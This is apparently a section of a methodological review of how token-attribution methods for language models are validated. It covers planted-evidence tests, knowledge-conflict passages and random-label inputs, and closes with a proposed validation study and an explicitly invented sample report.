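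*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses 2,000 prompts that each join a passage from a story to a passage from a science text, followed by a question about the science. In one example, the story passage describes a woman returning to her village after a storm, the science passage says that photosynthesis occurs mainly in the leaves, and the question asks where photosynthesis takes place. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking marked the answer and its supporting words, and only words that both marked count as evidence. The two models agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.89). A caption in the paper describes the labels as human-annotated, which contradicts this account.

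The paper scores each method by its Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA):

$$\text{DSA} = \sum_{i \in S_{\text{science}}} a_i - \sum_{j \in S_{\text{story}}} a_j$$

Here *a_i* is token *i*'s share of the total attribution, and the two sets contain the important tokens in each passage. Because the shares add up to one, DSA can't be higher than 1. Yet the paper reports 5.10 for its own method on Llama-3.1-70B and 3.78 for the next best, ReAGent. The published scores must use a different scale or formula, so they don't show how much of the attribution went to the right passage.

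These prompts establish only where the answer appears in the text. A large model can answer where photosynthesis takes place without the passage, so it may have used little of it. A tester could ask each question without the passage and keep only those the model gets wrong. The science passage is also always second, which favours any method that tends to highlight the end of a text.

### Answers the model can't know in advance

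Zhang and colleagues took a long irrelevant text, hid in it a sentence stating that the password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin", and asked for the password at the end. Because the fact is invented, the model could not have known the password from memory. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed the hit ratio, which is the share of a method's total score that falls on the system prompt (the general instructions at the start), the hidden sentence and the question.

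They tested seven existing methods and their own, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), which learns how much extra attention to each token makes the answer most likely. The table shows hit ratios in percent for two of their three models. It includes every method except attention rollout, which appears only in a chart.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
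|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Input-times-gradient | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail on long inputs. Their figures show that most of the weight falls on irrelevant text, but a low hit ratio doesn't necessarily mean a bad highlight. With 1,000 tokens, giving every token the same score produces a hit ratio of 7.5%, so about 75 tokens count as relevant. If a method scored each of these at 3 and every other token at 1, its hit ratio would be only 20%, even though its top 75 tokens would be the right ones. On Mistral, AT2's hit ratio was 2.8 times that of equal scores with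 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times with 10,000.

Answerability depends on the ranking of the words, so the two measures could disagree even if both work as intended. A validation study should count how many of the known words are in the highlight. It should also be stricter about which words qualify, because a method that put all its weight on "You are a helpful AI chat bot" would have a perfect hit ratio.

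The model must have used the word "Yin", since it could hardly have guessed an invented password. It is less clear whether it used the other words. For example, it might have looked for a word in quotation marks and ignored "Hagazin". In a second version, Zhang and colleagues hid three contradictory sentences, with the passwords "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", and the models consistently favoured the first. Artificially increasing attention to the second sentence raised the probability of "Vin" from about 14% to 40% and changed the answer. This version is better for checking highlights, because the answer shows which sentence the model used.

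As with other invented facts, the judge can copy the answer from the highlight, so the answerability rate would mostly measure whether a method highlighted the one word that gives the answer.

### Passages that contradict the model's memory

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses passages that contradict facts the model can already state correctly. For example, a model would normally answer "Newport" when asked where the football club Newport County A.F.C. has its headquarters. The prompt includes a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage.

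They tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters in four scenarios:

- one passage that contradicts the model's memory
- one irrelevant passage that contains a wrong answer, such as a text about a wrestling company in Santiago
- two passages that contradict the model's memory with different answers, such as Ankara and Calgary
- one irrelevant and one contradicting passage

They grouped the examples by the answer the model actually gave. Of the constructions covered here, this one gives the strongest evidence of what the model used, because a reply of "Calgary" identifies the passage as well as the word. Replies that seem to come from memory are less conclusive. In the Newport example, "Newport" appears in both the club's name and the passage's description of where the club is based, so the model could have copied it from the prompt.

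Sun and colleagues then asked two different things of each attribution method. One was whether its top five scores in the passage reveal if the model used the passage or its memory. The other was how high it ranks the answer word, measured by the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on. These are the results for a single contradicting passage:

| Method | Uncertainty about the source removed | Reciprocal rank of the answer word |
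|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation (a form of occlusion) | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Attention | about 9% | 0.147 |

MechLight, the paper's own method, finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the competing one and uses that head's attention weights as scores. The choice of head depends on which source the model answered from, so part of MechLight's result in the first column may come from that choice.

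Integrated gradients was nearly as good as MechLight at finding the answer word, but it revealed little about whether the model had used the passage. Answerability would probably rank the methods more like the second column, because a judge that sees "Ankara" can copy it. Even when the important words are known, the ranking can depend on what the highlights are being tested for, so testers have to decide that before they start a validation study.

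Sun and colleagues also compared these results with ordinary faithfulness scores, but drew two different conclusions. They call the poor results of integrated gradients and attention surprising because both methods score high on faithfulness. Elsewhere, they say the better results of feature ablation and MechLight confirm a potential link between faithfulness and usefulness. Both remarks refer to the same scores, so the study does not clearly show whether faithfulness scores can stand in for known evidence.

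When long prompts contained two passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages didn't remove these biases, which could come from the models or from the attribution methods. Either way, planted evidence needs to appear equally often in each position.

### Inputs with no evidence at all

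Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested what attribution methods highlight by default, using inputs with no evidence for the label. They made sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of commas and full stops, and gave each sequence a random label. They trained two small text classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on sets of 8,000 sequences, training each classifier ten times with different random seeds. With nothing to learn, the classifiers did no better than chance.

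For each of six attribution methods, they recorded the position of the top-scored token and compared the distribution of positions with an even distribution. Their measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On commas and full stops, plain gradients scored 0.66 with ModernBERT, while LIME scored 0.07. When each sequence contained many different punctuation marks, plain gradients scored 0.05 for position but 0.56 for preferring particular marks. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, so neither metric showed that plain gradients were the most biased.

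This construction guarantees only that no token is evidence for the label. It doesn't determine what the model used or where an answer is located. A classifier that has learned nothing still produces an output, which may depend more on the first token than on the rest. Kamp and colleagues therefore treat the preferences as the combined result of the attribution method, the model and the random seed.

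They also trained the classifiers to detect statements about causes. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and they appeared in all six possible orders. The most important sentence should then come first, second and third equally often. For BERT, the highlights were slightly biased towards the last sentence. Tests with planted evidence can easily use the same check.

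A method could have a higher answerability rate because it favors early words. The first three words of the LeBron James prompt are "LeBron", "James" and "professionally", and a judge who saw only those would probably answer "basketball". Selectors that always keep the first or last words are therefore useful baselines in a validation study.

### A validation study for answerability

None of these five studies compares answerability with known evidence. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they use a different measure. They removed the lowest-scored tokens from long questions and recorded how often a model still answered correctly. With 95% of the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B was right 51.2% of the time when ABO scored the tokens, 36.2% with AT2, 34.1% with AtMan, and about 10% with each of gradient norm, input-times-gradient and TDD.

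The agreement between this ranking and the one from hidden passwords can be calculated with Spearman's rank correlation. For *m* methods with a difference of *d_i* between the two ranks of method *i*, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

On a different 14-billion-parameter model with 1,000-token prompts, the hit ratios ranked the top three methods in the same order but reversed the bottom three. The correlation is 0.77, below the 0.89 that six methods need for significance at the 5% level. Counting the equal-scores baseline as a seventh method, ranked last both times, raises the correlation to 0.86 and lowers the threshold to 0.79. This makes the result significant without adding any information about the six real methods, so a validation study should calculate its main correlation without the baselines.

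The study itself could use prompts like this one:

"Dara grew up in Japan and Tomas grew up in Peru. Ines from Chile plays chess with Omar from Kenya. The capital of the country where Dara grew up is"

The answer, "Tokyo", isn't in the prompt, so the judge can't copy it. The explained model can't know where Dara grew up without reading the first sentence. The other names and countries make it hard to find the evidence with a simple rule such as keeping all names.

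The tester can check what the model used by changing one thing at a time. The answer should become "Cairo" if "Egypt" replaces "Japan", "Japanese" if "language" replaces "capital", and "Lima" if "Tomas" replaces "Dara" in the question. It should stay the same if the tester rewrites the sentence about chess. Only prompts that pass every check remain in the study. The planted words are then "Japan", "capital" and both occurrences of "Dara". Highlights could cover six of the 30 words. The tester should present the sentences before the question in every order.

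For each attribution method, the tester calculates the answerability rate and the average share of planted words in the highlight:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|h_n \cap E_n|}{|E_n|}$$

where *h_n* is the highlight and *E_n* the set of planted words in prompt *n*. The two measures won't agree perfectly. A judge can answer "Tokyo" from "Japan" and "capital" alone, but the explained model also needed "Dara" to choose between the countries.

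These prompts can't show whether answerability measures faithfulness, because the words the model used are also the words that would convince a reader. The study also needs prompts that a model answers by a shortcut, as Model B did with "professionally plays". The tester could fine-tune a copy of the model to answer "Tokyo" whenever a prompt mentions chess and "Oslo" whenever it doesn't. The copy answers the example prompt correctly, but only because the prompt mentions chess. Replacing "chess" with "tennis" should change the answer to "Oslo", and replacing "Japan" with "Egypt" should change nothing.

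As with Model B, the judge will probably fail on the accurate highlights. If the correlation were strongly positive on the ordinary prompts and negative on the shortcut prompts, that would mean answerability rewards plausible highlights whether or not they are faithful.

The ten methods from the Noiser study would be a reasonable starting point, with random, first-word, last-word and model-blind selectors as baselines. At least two judges from different model families should read every highlight, with a separate correlation for each judge. Resampling the prompts gives an interval for how well the rankings of these ten methods agree, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other methods. If the ten were a random sample of all methods, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.95.

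The tester can also make highlights of known quality without an attribution method. The tester starts with a highlight of the four planted words and two random ones, then replaces the planted words one at a time with other words from the prompt. On ordinary prompts, the answerability rate should fall with each replacement. If it falls only when "Japan" or "capital" is replaced, the rate is insensitive to the rest of the evidence.

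Human ratings would test the claim that answerability measures plausibility. People would see the prompt, the model's answer and a highlight, and rate from 1 to 5 how convincing the highlighted words are as a reason for the answer. With 100 prompts, four highlights per prompt and three raters per highlight, the 1,200 ratings would cost about 100 dollars, assuming 20 seconds per rating and the 15 dollars an hour that Hase and Bansal paid. The tester should compare highlights of the same prompt, since some answers are easier to justify than others. Half of the prompts should be shortcut prompts, to see whether people also prefer "Japan" and "capital" to "chess".

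### What a report on one method should contain

The following report describes occlusion in an imaginary study of this kind. All names of models and all results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Explained model | Model X, 8 billion parameters, version of 3 March |
| Judges | Judge 1 and Judge 2, from two other model families, greedy decoding |
| Prompts | 800 written, 690 answered correctly, 600 passed the replacement checks |
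| Scores | Drop in the answer's probability when one token is removed, summed over each word |
| Highlight | Six of 30 words by signed score, in original order, ties broken at random |
| Match | One whole word, ignoring capitals and punctuation |
| Shortcut prompts | 200, with a fine-tuned copy of Model X |

The results for the 600 ordinary prompts include the baselines.

| Words given to the judge | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Planted words included |
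|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Model-blind selector, tuned on Judge 1 | 97% | 88% | 58% |
| Occlusion | 62% | 58% | 71% |
| Random content words | 7% | 6% | 38% |
| Random words | 3% | 3% | 20% |
| No words | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 95% interval for each occlusion rate extends about 4 percentage points in either direction, so sampling error does not explain occlusion's lead over random words. On the scale from random words to the full prompt, occlusion scores 0.62 with Judge 1 and 0.59 with Judge 2. The model-blind selector has a far higher rate than occlusion but selects fewer of the planted words, so ranking the two by rate alone would put them in the wrong order.

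When the tester kept the highlighted words and rewrote the rest of the prompt, Model X kept its answer on 49% of the prompts. Model X and Judge 1 both succeeded on 45%, only Judge 1 on 17%, only Model X on 4%, and neither on 34%. Most of the prompts where only Judge 1 succeeded lacked at least one "Dara".

On the shortcut prompts, occlusion highlighted "chess" 92% of the time, but Judge 1 recovered the answer from only 14% of the highlights.

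People rated 100 of the occlusion highlights, half from shortcut prompts. The average rating was 3.8 when Judge 1 had recovered the answer and 2.4 when it hadn't. The tester publishes every prompt, highlight, reply and rating, so others can apply a different matching rule or add a third judge without repeating the attribution.
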